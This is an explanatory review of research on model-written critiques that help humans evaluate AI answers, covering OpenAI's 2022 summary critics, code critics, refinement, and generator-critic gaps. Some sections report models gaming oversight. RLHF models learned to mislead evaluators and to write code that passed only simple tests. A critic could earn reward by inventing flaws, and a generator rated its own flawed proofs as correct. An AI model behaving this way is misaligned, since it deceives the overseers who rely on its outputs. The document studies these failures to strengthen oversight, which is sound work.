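# The critique ability of language models and AI-assisted human evaluation

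## What a model-written critique is, and what it must do to help a human evaluator

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer text a user gives it. A model that writes answers can also write critiques. A critique is a comment, in plain language, on one specific flaw in an answer. It is meant to help the evaluator, the person who judges the answer, notice a flaw they might otherwise miss.

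Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write critiques, and *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* gives a representative example. The task is to summarize the setting of a short story whose narrator remembers a quiet king who gave no orders and did the work himself. The excerpt ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom with a good and active king, and the critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." Anyone with the story can check this in seconds by looking for the word Minecraft. A reader who has only skimmed the story has little reason to suspect the summary, which is fluent and contains nothing odd.

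Summarizing the story is here the base task, the task whose answers someone has to evaluate. Saunders and colleagues trained each of their models to play several roles around it:

| Role | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | question | answer |
| Discriminator | question, answer | a score for whether the answer has a flaw |
| Critic | question, answer | critique |
| Judge of helpfulness | question, answer, critique | whether the critique is valid and useful |

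An answer is critiqueable if it contains any flaw that someone could point out. The discriminator estimates how likely that is. Given the question "does this answer have a flaw?", it assigns probabilities to "yes" and "no", and the score is the probability of "yes" divided by their sum. A score of 0.9 gives an evaluator a reason to worry, but she needs a critique to tell her what to check. Whether a critique is helpful is also a yes-or-no question, which a person, a fixed rule or a model can answer.

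### Why human ratings need help

Developers train most chat models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those judgments, and developers adjust the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that this works because people can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than they can write a good one. The researchers expect judging to lose this advantage as models improve.

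Human evaluation fails first on long or difficult answers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), a plain-language account of the Saunders work, gives the examples of finding every bug in a codebase and every factual error in a long essay. If raters systematically miss some kind of error, training won't penalize the model for it, and the model may learn to produce answers that only look good.

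Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to choose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The evaluators could see the model's choice and its supporting argument. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it. The researchers compared outputs from before and after RLHF. Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the set-up, while correctness barely changed. On the reading questions, with a reward model fitted to that task, evaluators approved 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. Their overall error rate reached 58.5%, which is worse than chance. For programs, approval of wrong answers rose by 18.3 points.

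In the programming experiment, the students tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, so the researchers built a training reward that used only the two simplest tests. The model therefore learned to write programs that passed tests of that sort but failed on harder inputs. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the figures are a poor guide to how well an expert with more time would do. But the pressure to exploit weak checking comes from the training method, and would exist with any rater who consistently missed the same kind of error.

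### The bet that checking is easier than finding

The case for critiques rests on a bet: a person can check a stated flaw more easily than she can find it. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption, and one of their test tasks, a logic puzzle known as 3-SAT, shows it at its cleanest. The solver must set a number of variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. In their example, an answer sets nine variables, among them a and f to false and g to true. The critique names one clause that fails:

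¬g ∨ f ∨ a ("not g, or f, or a")

To check the critique, the evaluator looks up three values and sees that every part of the clause is false. Without the critique, she would have to check the clauses one by one until she found the false one. To solve the puzzle herself, she might have to try many of the 2⁹ = 512 possible settings.

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the effort they need, draws the same distinction. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly (in a number of steps that grows only as a power of the problem's size), and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Most researchers believe that NP is larger, though nobody has proved it. Saunders and colleagues put the human in the place of the quick but limited computer. If people train a model by demonstration, they can teach it only what they can solve. If they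 train it by rating its answers, they need only be able to check. With a critic the requirement drops again, and the question becomes whether there is an answer A that survives every critique C:

∃A ∀C: C is not a valid critique of A

The evaluator only has to judge each critique C, not the whole answer A. This is an analogy, and it assumes that the critic finds a valid critique whenever one exists. A valid critique is enough to show that an answer is flawed, but real critics miss flaws, so a critic's failure to find any is very little evidence that the answer is sound.

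A similar asymmetry appears in mazes, the main example in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). If a model claims that a maze has a way out and highlights the path, a person can trace it and confirm the claim. If the path runs through a wall, she knows the path is bad, but there may still be another way out. Fok and Weld surveyed experiments in which an AI system advised a human decision-maker, and they argue that an explanation helps only as far as it lets the person verify the advice. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's verdict, a common kind of explanation, does not let the person do this. They also think that most tasks allow little easy verification, whatever the explanation looks like, so critiques may not work for every task.

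Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested something close to the bet with 32 graduates. On school mathematics questions, people who answered alone got 66.29% right. People who compared two worked answers got 82.50%, and people who also saw and judged between two critiques of those answers got 90.62%. Each stage took about 15 minutes per question. Some of this gain comes from pooling work, since the last group had two answers and two critiques to draw on. To allow for that, the researchers took a majority vote among five independent answers, which took about the same total effort and reached 81.81%. Judging critiques therefore added about nine points over the vote in mathematics. On questions from the Chinese civil service exam it added 2.35 points, which is one or two questions in a set of 64. This is decent support for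 the bet on multiple-choice questions with human-written critiques, and weaker support for anything beyond that.

On some questions, checking a critique is roughly as hard as evaluating the answer without it. Saunders and colleagues give the example of how to solve climate change. A critic might object that a proposed plan would do more economic damage than it prevents. To check this objection, the evaluator has to answer complex economic questions, which may themselves depend on predictions about the effects of climate change. Ordinary software can pose a milder version of the problem. McAleese and colleagues note that a complex bug may extend over many lines and be hard to locate or explain, but they did not study such bugs.

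### Four achievements that are easy to run together

Even where checking is easy, a good critique does not guarantee a good outcome. Four different achievements can go under the name of "critiques that help":

1. The critic writes valid critiques.
2. People who are given the critiques find more flaws.
3. People who are given the critiques reach more accurate verdicts.
4. Models trained on those verdicts are better.

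Each can hold without the next.

Researchers usually describe the validity of critiques with two quantities. Recall is the share of an answer's real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. If an answer has four flaws, and a critic makes five complaints of which three are right, its recall is 3/4 and its precision is 3/5. McAleese and colleagues call wrong complaints like the other two "hallucinated bugs". They found that critics that write more catch more bugs but also make more spurious claims, so higher recall tends to come with lower precision. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), which is about video captions, uses much the same criteria for its human annotators, under the names "complete" and "accurate". It also requires a critique to be constructive, meaning that it explains how to fix the flaw.

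Neither quantity measures whether a critique matters. A nitpick, a complaint that is true but trivial, does not lower precision. One of the random samples that Saunders and colleagues published is a summary of why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, wanted a narrower view of human rights. The critic produced five different critiques of it, all about the spelling of "principals", which should have been "principles". A human judge marked three of them as helpful. All five were valid, but they would not have helped an evaluator tell whether the summary got Pompeo's reasons right.

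Critiques can help people find flaws they would have missed. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, evaluators found a planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. But evaluators must also decide how much the flaws matter and whether the answer is acceptable, or better than a rival, so the accuracy of their verdicts has to be measured separately. In McAleese and colleagues' work on code, critics helped contractors write more comprehensive reviews of ordinary programs. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a hard competition problem and had 20 minutes to decide which one passed all the tests, without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not help significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many times to get solutions difficult enough for the experiment, while the critic had only one attempt at each. The critic was also an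 early version, so the result does not show that critiques cannot help with such choices.

In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, the rate at which experts caught errors was also a poor guide to how often they changed their own ratings. Experts caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted in the judge's output and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct output. They revised their ratings at nearly the same rate, 21% for planted errors and 17% for correct output. Some of the decisions to keep a rating were surely right, since an expert who sees that the AI judge is wrong has good reason to keep her own rating.

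Critiques can also change evaluators' verdicts without improving them. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a conference paper based on one detailed AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove very little, but they fit a familiar worry about anchoring, which is that people who read the same list of faults may agree because of what the list includes, whether or not it includes the right faults.

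McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed, without testing, that giving raters critiques leads to better models. A proper test would run RLHF twice, with and without critiques for the raters, and compare the resulting models, but they judged this too expensive. They also note that the assumption could be false because a critic may remove some human biases and introduce new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings can degrade training. Occasional carelessness does less harm, because random mistakes average out with enough data. The raters' average accuracy could therefore rise while their remaining errors all lean the same way, and RLHF would train that bias into the model.

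### When assistance reliably improves judgment

Critique assistance reliably improves human judgment when the assisted evaluator is more accurate than both the unaided evaluator and the deference baseline, on tasks that are hard for the evaluator, and over repeated tests. The deference baseline is the accuracy she would get by simply accepting the model's answer every time. The accuracy part of the definition can be written as:

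accuracy(assisted) > max[accuracy(unaided), accuracy(deference)]

People most often leave out the comparison between assisted evaluators and simply accepting the model's verdict. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, built a model that checks facts in AI-written sentences. It was right 87.7% of the time, while people working alone were right 75.1% of the time. Assistance that raised those people to 85% would have looked like a large success, but the developers would have got better verdicts from the model alone. Fok and Weld find this pattern in a group of earlier studies, where explanations raised people's accuracy but never above the model's own, so the gain may have come from blind trust in a system that was better than they were. Jain and colleagues did beat the model alone, reaching 91.3% by accepting its verdict where it was confident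 and passing the other sentences to people, who saw the search results and evidence the model had gathered but not its reasoning or verdict. When the display included the model's verdict and confidence, people relied on it too much.

The tasks have to be hard because a critic can add little on easy ones. OpenAI conceded that its own experiment had this problem, because people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. But if nobody knows the right verdict on a hard task, researchers cannot score the evaluator's. Saunders and colleagues suggest making the task hard for the evaluator in particular, by giving her less time or choosing someone with less expertise, and treating the judgment of better-informed people as the truth.

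Jain and colleagues provide direct evidence that assistance needs repeated testing, since a single session with new raters would have missed how its effects changed with practice. As their raters got better at the task on their own, even showing them evidence alone eventually stopped helping. By then, the forms of assistance that steered raters more strongly towards the model's view had begun to make their verdicts worse.

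## Summary critics at OpenAI in 2022: larger models, better critiques, more flaws found

Saunders and colleagues tested critique assistance on summaries of short texts, where people can already find many flaws without help. They first had evaluators compare answers, but the gains from model-written critiques were too small to distinguish from noise. They then switched to counting the flaws an evaluator found in a single answer, which they expected to be the easiest effect to measure. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence about whether critiques help evaluators find flaws, but weak evidence about whether they make evaluators' verdicts more accurate.

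### One model for every role

The base task was topic-based summarization. The model gets a text and a question about one aspect of it, such as the tension in a story or the history of a church, and writes an answer of up to a paragraph. Contractors wrote more than 6,000 such questions and summaries on more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles (mostly news). They aimed for questions that a keyword search could not answer and usually added one that the passage did not cover. The right answer to that one was to leave it blank.

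The researchers collected training data in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote questions and summaries, and a model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors read the model's summaries and wrote critiques, each about a single issue, often with a revised summary that fixed it. If a contractor found nothing to criticize, the summary counted as free of flaws.
3. Contractors read between 8 and 16 model-written critiques per summary and marked the helpful ones.

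After each round, the researchers trained a new model on all the data collected so far. By the end, the training set for this task held 15,277 examples of critiques and 41,724 judgments of helpfulness. The training was supervised, so the model learned to reproduce what contractors had written and got no reward for critiques that worked well. Saunders and colleagues note that such a model is unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

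The researchers deliberately trained a single model for all the roles. A separate generator might have learned things that the critic had not. With joint training, anything the model had learned that could expose a mistake was at least present in the critic. The critic had to produce a critique every time, even for a perfect summary, but its critiqueability score could be used to decide whether to request a critique, and its helpfulness score to decide whether to keep it.

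The researchers used five pre-trained models of different capability. The models differed in their training data, among other things, so ranking them by size would have been misleading. The researchers ranked them by loss on held-out fine-tuning data, which measures how badly a model predicts human-written text it has not seen. Where they could compare models directly, those with more parameters had lower loss. But loss makes it hard to tell how much larger or more expensive a model would have to be to reach a given quality of critique. The fine-tuning data also included critiques, so a model's loss partly measures how well it predicts human critiques. Some of the link between "scale" and good critiques may therefore come from how the researchers measured scale.

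### Eight critiques on the screen

For the main experiment, the researchers used longer passages, of 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, to see a larger effect. Each question had three answers: one from the best model, one that a contractor wrote honestly, and one that the same contractor wrote with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect. Evaluators saw each kind of answer either with or without help, which gave six conditions. For each question, a different person covered each condition, and none of them had seen the passage before.

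Their job was to write as many different critiques as they could, reading only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. They also rated the answer from 1 to 7, with 7 for a perfect one.

Assisted evaluators saw up to eight critiques from the same model that had produced the model-written answers. The researchers sampled the critiques at eight levels of randomness, removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's own helpfulness score, which evaluators could see. Evaluators could copy a critique into their own list with one click and edit it there.

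Across the three kinds of answer, evaluators with help wrote about 50% more critiques. The more detailed results were:

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers in which the evaluator found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model answers (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
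| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The lower ratings and the extra flaws found in model answers don't show whether the help did any good. An evaluator who sees eight complaints may accept bad ones, and a misleading critique of a good answer can look much like a good critique of a bad one. The contractors who had written the misleading answers knew what was wrong with them, so they checked afterwards whether the evaluators had found the planted flaw. They also judged whether each of the evaluators' critiques was valid. The last three rows of the table give the results of these checks. The share of valid critiques barely changed, so evaluators were not simply accepting every critique they were shown.

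Saunders and colleagues write that evaluators with help found planted flaws "50% more often", but a rise from 27% to 45% is an increase of about two thirds. The margins in the table are one standard error, and the gap of 18 percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. Evaluators with help also wrote slightly more valid critiques that went beyond the planted flaw (0.24 against 0.18 per answer), but this difference is well within noise.

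Even with help, evaluators missed more than half of the planted flaws. Without help, they found fewer than one would expect from people who had no time limit and were told to find nearly everything. Much of the critic's benefit may have come from pointing out flaws that the evaluators could have found themselves by reading more carefully.

Assisted evaluators used about as many of the model's critiques as unaided evaluators wrote on their own. If assistance raised the total by about half, assisted evaluators wrote only around half as many critiques themselves as unaided evaluators did. Some of that drop is harmless, since a person has no reason to write out a complaint the model has already made. But it means the model's critiques partly replaced the evaluators' own search for flaws, and evaluators edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they used.

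Some of the published samples show how critiques affected evaluators. One misleading summary claimed that the screenwriter Andrew Birkin was reckless "before he moved into a silver bus". The unaided evaluator wrote only that the response misconstrued certain details. The model's critique was that the text contains nothing about Birkin moving into a silver bus, and the assisted evaluator used this point. In another case, an honest, human-written summary of a story about a dead co-worker placed the two men at a "court". The unaided evaluator gave it 7 out of 7, while the evaluator who saw a critique explaining that they worked at a golf course gave it a 5. The critique is right, but two points is a lot to lose for one wrong word when the summary had the death and the failed rescue correct. The two evaluators might have given different ratings even without the critique.

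The critic sometimes failed. One contractor altered an honest summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's duties by removing the statement that it had almost 50 responsibilities. Neither evaluator noticed the omission, and the one assisted by the critic instead adopted a complaint about the Customs and Excise Division that the model itself had scored 0.04 for helpfulness.

Earlier in the project, the researchers had compared four critiques with eight:

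| Help | Minutes per answer | Critiques found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.27 ± 0.31 | 0.74 ± 0.05 |
| Four critiques | 5.82 ± 0.27 | 1.06 ± 0.07 |
| Eight critiques | 6.26 ± 0.27 | 1.31 ± 0.08 |

Doubling the number of critiques nearly doubled the gain, and evaluators did not take measurably longer than when they worked unaided. In the main experiment, too, assistance made little difference to the time taken, apart from about an extra minute for each additional critique. Adding quotations from the passage to support each critique saved evaluators a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws. Simply highlighting the words shared by the critique and the passage saved almost as much time.

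### Minor flaws, familiar critics and uncertain truth

Most of the additional critiques were minor. Contractors graded severity in four steps from minor to critical, each meant to be about twice as serious as the one before. Major and critical flaws also increased, but by less. Most model-written critiques were about omissions. Such a critique can be made of nearly any short summary, and it is harder to dismiss than a false claim of error. Evaluators also found modestly more inaccuracies with help.

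The critic was trained on data from the same pool of contractors who then served as evaluators. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they were in effect using the model to "bootstrap our labelers to be more careful at the base task". Evaluators with assistance saw the sort of complaint their colleagues tended to make, which they might not have thought of at that moment. Such reminders are useful, and may be all a company needs if its raters are careless. But their usefulness doesn't show whether a critic can point out flaws that the whole pool would have missed, as assistance would have to do once answers become too hard for any of them.

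Researchers also had no independent standard for what counts as a flaw in a summary. When contractors compared two critiques of the same answer, they agreed about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. Later work suggests that the problem is serious. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), researchers asked different groups whether 96 summaries of stories were consistent with the originals. Workers from the crowdsourcing site MTurk judged 97% of them consistent, freelancers from Upwork 64%, and the researchers themselves 45%. Changing who reads the summaries can therefore change the share judged flawed by more than critiques did in 2022. The same figures also make it plausible that ordinary evaluators miss many real errors and that critics could help find them.

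One reason may be that people average their impressions when they give a summary a single label. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence on four widely used benchmarks in *Averaging Bias*. Human labels for whole summaries matched the average of the sentence scores better than they matched the official rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. A manual review confirmed that a substantial share of summaries people labelled faithful contained real errors. If evaluators tend to forgive a bad sentence among good ones, a critique that points to that sentence could plausibly correct their judgment, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

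### Do critics keep up with better answers?

An evaluator judging a model's best answers needs a critic that can find flaws in them. In the 2022 experiment, the same model wrote both the answers and the critiques. It is not obvious that this should work, because a model that could recognize a mistake might have avoided it in the first place. But checking an answer may be easier than finding one, for models as well as for people.

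As models improve, they make fewer mistakes as generators, and the remaining mistakes may be subtler, but they also get better at finding mistakes as critics. The share of summaries in which contractors found no flaw was under 15% for the worst model and over 30% for the best. Saunders and colleagues separated the two effects by having critics of every size criticize answers from generators of every size. Answers from larger generators were harder for a given critic to criticize, even among answers in which a contractor had found a flaw. Larger critics wrote helpful critiques of a given generator's answers more often. When each model criticized its own answers, the critic's improvement outweighed the added difficulty, and self-critiques became more helpful with scale. OpenAI described this as scale improving critique-writing more than summary-writing.

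This was the most hopeful result of the work. If it holds, a developer who builds a better generator also gets a critic that can find flaws in its answers, and human evaluation need not fall behind. The critics were still weak in absolute terms. The best one wrote helpful critiques more often than InstructGPT, OpenAI's general instruction-following model at the time, which was not trained on the task. But human critiques were helpful substantially more often than those of either model.

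The trend itself is also open to doubt. The training set contained more critiques of answers from larger models, which could have given those models an advantage in critiquing their own answers, though the researchers thought this effect was minimal. They also repeated the test on four artificial tasks for which a program could check whether a critique was right: adding six-digit numbers, solving 3-SAT puzzles, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering multiple-choice questions about a passage. For example, a valid critique of a sum names one wrong digit and gives its correct value. For these tasks, each model trained on critiques of answers from a generator of its own size. When answers were wrong, larger models generally wrote better self-critiques, but the pattern was less consistent than for summaries.

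Saunders and colleagues cautioned that they had "no strong reason to believe positive critique scaling to be a fundamental trend", and they did not know whether it would hold if both the generator and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. They also measured whether a model's written critiques could express everything that its yes-or-no scores detected, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two was closing.

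Later measurements partly support the trend. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models gained by checking their own answers. Very small models gained nothing with almost any method of checking, although they could answer some of the questions. With some methods, the gain relative to the room for improvement grew steadily with pre-training compute, but with others it did not, and even some medium-sized models gained nothing. So the gain seems to depend on the method of checking as well as the model's size. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) also reports a threshold. A model with one billion parameters often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when it revised them using its own feedback, while models with 12 billion or more made better use of feedback over several rounds. The researchers found no consensus on whether larger models are generally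 better at improving themselves, since other teams had reported gains with models as small as 1.5 billion parameters.

### Using critiques to rewrite answers

If a critique identifies a real flaw, the model should be able to use it to write a better answer. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of rewriting. In direct refinement, the model was given its answer and asked to improve it. In critique-conditional refinement, it was also given a critique to address. The researchers chose critiques using best-of-N, drawing up to eight and keeping the one with the highest helpfulness score. The model could also keep its original answer if it scored the rewrite as worse on critiqueability. Human judges then compared the results with the originals.

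Larger models improved their summaries both by refining them directly and by using critiques, while smaller models gained little or nothing. When they could not keep the original summary, small models were exceptionally bad at using critiques. For large models, using critiques seemed to give better rewrites than direct refinement, but only when the critiques were selected by best-of-N. All the results were noisy.

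One sample shows why the advantage was hard to establish. A summary of an article about a 1997 cricket tournament named the venue and the three teams but not the winner. A randomly drawn critique identified the tournament's format as missing, and the model added it. The best of eight critiques identified a more important omission, the winner, and the model added that Sri Lanka had won. The model wrote the same sentence about Sri Lanka when it refined the summary directly, without a critique.

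Critiques also take computing time that could be used for other methods. Having the model write eight new answers and keep the one it scored highest worked about as well as refinement with selected critiques. Generating eight direct refinements and keeping the best seemed to work even better. A developer who wanted only better summaries, and not help for evaluators, would have had little reason to use critiques.

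Six months later, *Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reported nearly the opposite pattern. Models revised harmful responses either directly or after writing a critique. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions more harmless, but made no noticeable difference for large models. The large model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally more harmless than the original responses. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The two results aren't directly comparable, since removing harmful content is a different task from finding what a summary left out. Still, an improved revision is clearly poor evidence that the critique before it was correct.

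*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) again finds the largest benefit in weak models, this time in mathematics. Adding a separate critique step improved refinement in most settings. It raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, from 55.6% to 58.0%, and its score on the harder AIME25 competition from zero to 6.67%, or two problems out of 30. These gains are small, but they are evidence against any simple rule from 2022 that only large models can use critiques.

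Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tried to find what limits refinement. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law and the humanities, and passed an answer only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. Models that tried to improve their own answers over five rounds barely improved, and the pass rates of the strongest commercial reasoning models changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate rose from 29.5% to 31.3%, but it reached 75.8% when the researchers showed it the checklist. When the researchers told models which items their answers had failed, several passed more than 95% of the problems by the fifth round.

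This suggests that finding flaws is more of a bottleneck than fixing them, at least for the models of 2025. The test somewhat overstates the benefit of outside feedback, because the hints came from the grader's own checklist, which an ordinary critic wouldn't have. Requiring every item to be met also hides partial improvements, which the human comparisons of 2022 could have detected.

Part of the difficulty may be specific to a model's own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle errors in their own text and errors from outside. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they had the knowledge to catch. For Claude Sonnet 4, one of the stronger models tested, the figure was 41.4%. The critics of 2022 were probably less affected, because they read a finished answer as input and were asked directly to find a flaw.

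### Training the critic and the generator by reinforcement learning

Saunders and colleagues left open how reinforcement learning would affect the balance between answers and critiques. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues applied it to critics and moved from summaries to code, where deliberately inserted bugs gave them more reliable ground truth. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead describes a method that rewards a critique when it leads to a better rewritten answer, across five tasks including summarization. Its designers argue that critics trained on people's preferences between critiques are of little use for refining answers.

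The most direct test of the open question comes from mathematics. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to write proofs and to criticize them, alternating between the two roles. The critic, which they call a verifier, lists the problems in a proof and gives it a score s′ of 0, 0.5 or 1. Its initial reward depended on how close this came to an expert's score s:

reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

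A critic could earn the full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it invented the flaws it listed. The researchers trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws existed and justified the score, then multiplied the reward by the result. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and the scores were no less accurate, though that same checking model measured the quality.

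The generator's ability to criticize its own proofs did not improve just because its proofs did. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues fixed this by giving honest self-assessment 24% of the weight in the generator's reward. Its proofs then improved substantially over repeated rounds of self-criticism and revision. Human experts confirmed that, with a very large amount of computation, the model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

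The researchers also had to keep giving the critic harder proofs so that it didn't fall behind. They ran it many times on each new proof, had the model check the complaints, and used the results as training data. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labeling entirely, and spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The two abilities can therefore improve together under reinforcement learning, but here they did so because the researchers worked separately on improving the critic. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) proposes a similar alternation for tasks without checkable answers, and rewards a critique only if it names a real weakness, the generator acts on it, and that aspect of the answer improves.

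*Critique-Coder* (2025) suggests that critique training does not always produce a good critic of finished work. Reinforcement learning on critiques made a four-billion-parameter programming model better at writing code. The researchers then had it write ten solutions to each problem, critique each one 64 times, and keep the solution that its critiques most often judged correct, but this did not improve its results. They concluded that the training had improved the model's reasoning before it answered but had not made it a reliable judge of its answers afterwards.

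## The gaps between generating, judging and critiquing an answer

The same model can give an evaluator different amounts of information as a critic and as a discriminator. The summary of Mike Pompeo's views on human rights, which drew five complaints about the spelling of "principals", had a critiqueability score of 0.51. The misspelling may explain the whole score, but the score may also reflect a problem with the content that none of the five critiques mentioned. An evaluator would not learn about that problem from reading them. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure such omissions using the CD gap, the amount by which a model's skill as a discriminator exceeds its skill as a critic.

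They expected most tasks to have a gap between judging and critiquing. People can tell cats from dogs at a glance but struggle to explain why the cat in a particular photo is not a dog. They thought critiquing was easier than generating for some tasks but not for others. Criticizing a weak story plot takes less skill than writing a good story, but someone who knows how to smile for a camera may be unable to say why another person's smile looks false.

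The gaps matter because they would affect training. Suppose evaluators need a critic's help to judge answers to a hard task. If the generator can write good answers but the critic can't explain why some others are worse, evaluators will approve the worse ones too, and training will favor answers whose flaws the critic can't explain. To avoid this, the critic must be at least as capable as the generator, so the GC gap must not be negative. Closing the CD gap is a more ambitious goal, since the model would have to be able to explain to people what is wrong with every answer it recognizes as poor. Saunders and colleagues call this whole argument "highly speculative".

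Critiques may still be useful when the discriminator is better than the critic, although a developer might then prefer to train on the discriminator's scores alone. A discriminator learns from human labels, including their mistakes. If no human has discovered a common security vulnerability, people will label code containing it as safe, and the discriminator will learn to do the same. A critic might still describe the vulnerability in a way that a person could verify. Developers also know little about how a discriminator will score new kinds of answers, whereas a person can follow a critique and check it.

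### Putting the three abilities on one scale

An answer, a probability and a written comment aren't directly comparable. Saunders and colleagues got around this by using the discriminator and the critic to choose between answers, and then measuring the quality of the answers they chose:

- **G** is the average quality of a single answer from the generator.
- **D** is the average quality when the generator writes two answers and the discriminator keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
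- **C** is the average quality when the critic writes one critique of each of the two answers, a human judges how severe a flaw each critique identifies, and the answer with the less severe flaw wins. An unhelpful critique counts as the least severe.

The GD gap is D − G, the GC gap is C − G, and the CD gap is D − C.

They preferred this to measuring how often the discriminator labels answers correctly. Better generators produce fewer flawed answers, so a discriminator's accuracy would depend partly on whether it had adjusted to the share of flawed answers. A discriminator can also do well by noticing that a question is difficult, without telling good answers from bad ones. Choosing between two answers to the same question avoids both problems.

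For summaries, they measured quality by the 1-to-7 rating, by the share of answers without a flaw, and by the win rate against the generator's own single answers. The win rate makes models of different sizes easier to compare, because G is then always 0.5. When answers are simply right or wrong, and a tie counts as half a win, it follows directly from accuracy:

win rate = (1 + accuracy − generator accuracy) / 2

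Here "accuracy" is the share of chosen answers that are right. On such tasks, a random choice between two answers gives a win rate of 0.5 and a perfect choice gives at most 0.625, so gaps of a few hundredths are not negligible.

### Why a better generator can shrink the gap

Suppose a generator is right 60% of the time and writes two independent answers to each question. Both are right in 36% of pairs, both are wrong in 16%, and exactly one is right in 48%. Choosing between the answers affects accuracy only in these mixed pairs. Suppose the discriminator picks the right answer in 80% of them, and the critic, with a human judging its critiques, does so in 70%. The discriminator then reaches an accuracy of 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.8 = 74.4%, and the critic reaches 69.6%.

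Now replace the generator with one that is right 90% of the time, and leave the discriminator and the critic exactly as good at mixed pairs as before:

| | Generator right 60% of the time | Generator right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pairs | 48% | 18% |
| Accuracy, discriminator chooses | 74.4% | 95.4% |
| Accuracy, critic's critiques decide | 69.6% | 93.6% |
| Win rate, D | 0.572 | 0.527 |
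| Win rate, C | 0.548 | 0.518 |
| CD gap | 0.024 | 0.009 |

The CD gap has fallen by more than 60%, although the critic is no better at expressing what the discriminator detects. There are simply fewer pairs in which the difference can show. If p is the generator's accuracy, and d and c are the shares of mixed pairs in which the discriminator and the critic lead to the right choice, then:

CD gap = p(1 − p)(d − c)

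The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the generator is right half the time and shrinks towards zero as its accuracy approaches 100%. If the CD gap falls as models grow, the cause could therefore be critics catching up, generators improving, or both. Dividing the gap by p(1 − p) recovers the difference between d and c, which is 0.1 in both columns. Real questions differ in difficulty, so researchers would have to count the mixed pairs instead.

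The distortion can also hide progress. If flawless summaries count as right answers, p was roughly 15% for the worst model of 2022 and 30% for the best, so p(1 − p) rises from about 0.13 to 0.21. If the CD gap on this measure stayed constant, the critic's disadvantage in mixed pairs would have shrunk by about 40%. This is only a rough calculation, but it suggests that a constant gap is weak evidence that critics failed to catch up.

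### The gaps OpenAI found in 2022

The GD and GC gaps were consistently positive, except where models could not do the task at all. Choosing answers by critique therefore beat taking the generator's first answer. On summaries, both gaps may have grown slightly with model size.

The CD gap was positive on summaries and 3-SAT puzzles, but negative on addition, RACE (multiple-choice questions about a passage) and, in an appendix, alphabetizing. On summaries, it stayed approximately constant as models became more capable. On most of the artificial tasks it may have fallen with model size, but on RACE it rose. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the gaps depend on the task and that it was unclear whether the CD gap could be closed in general.

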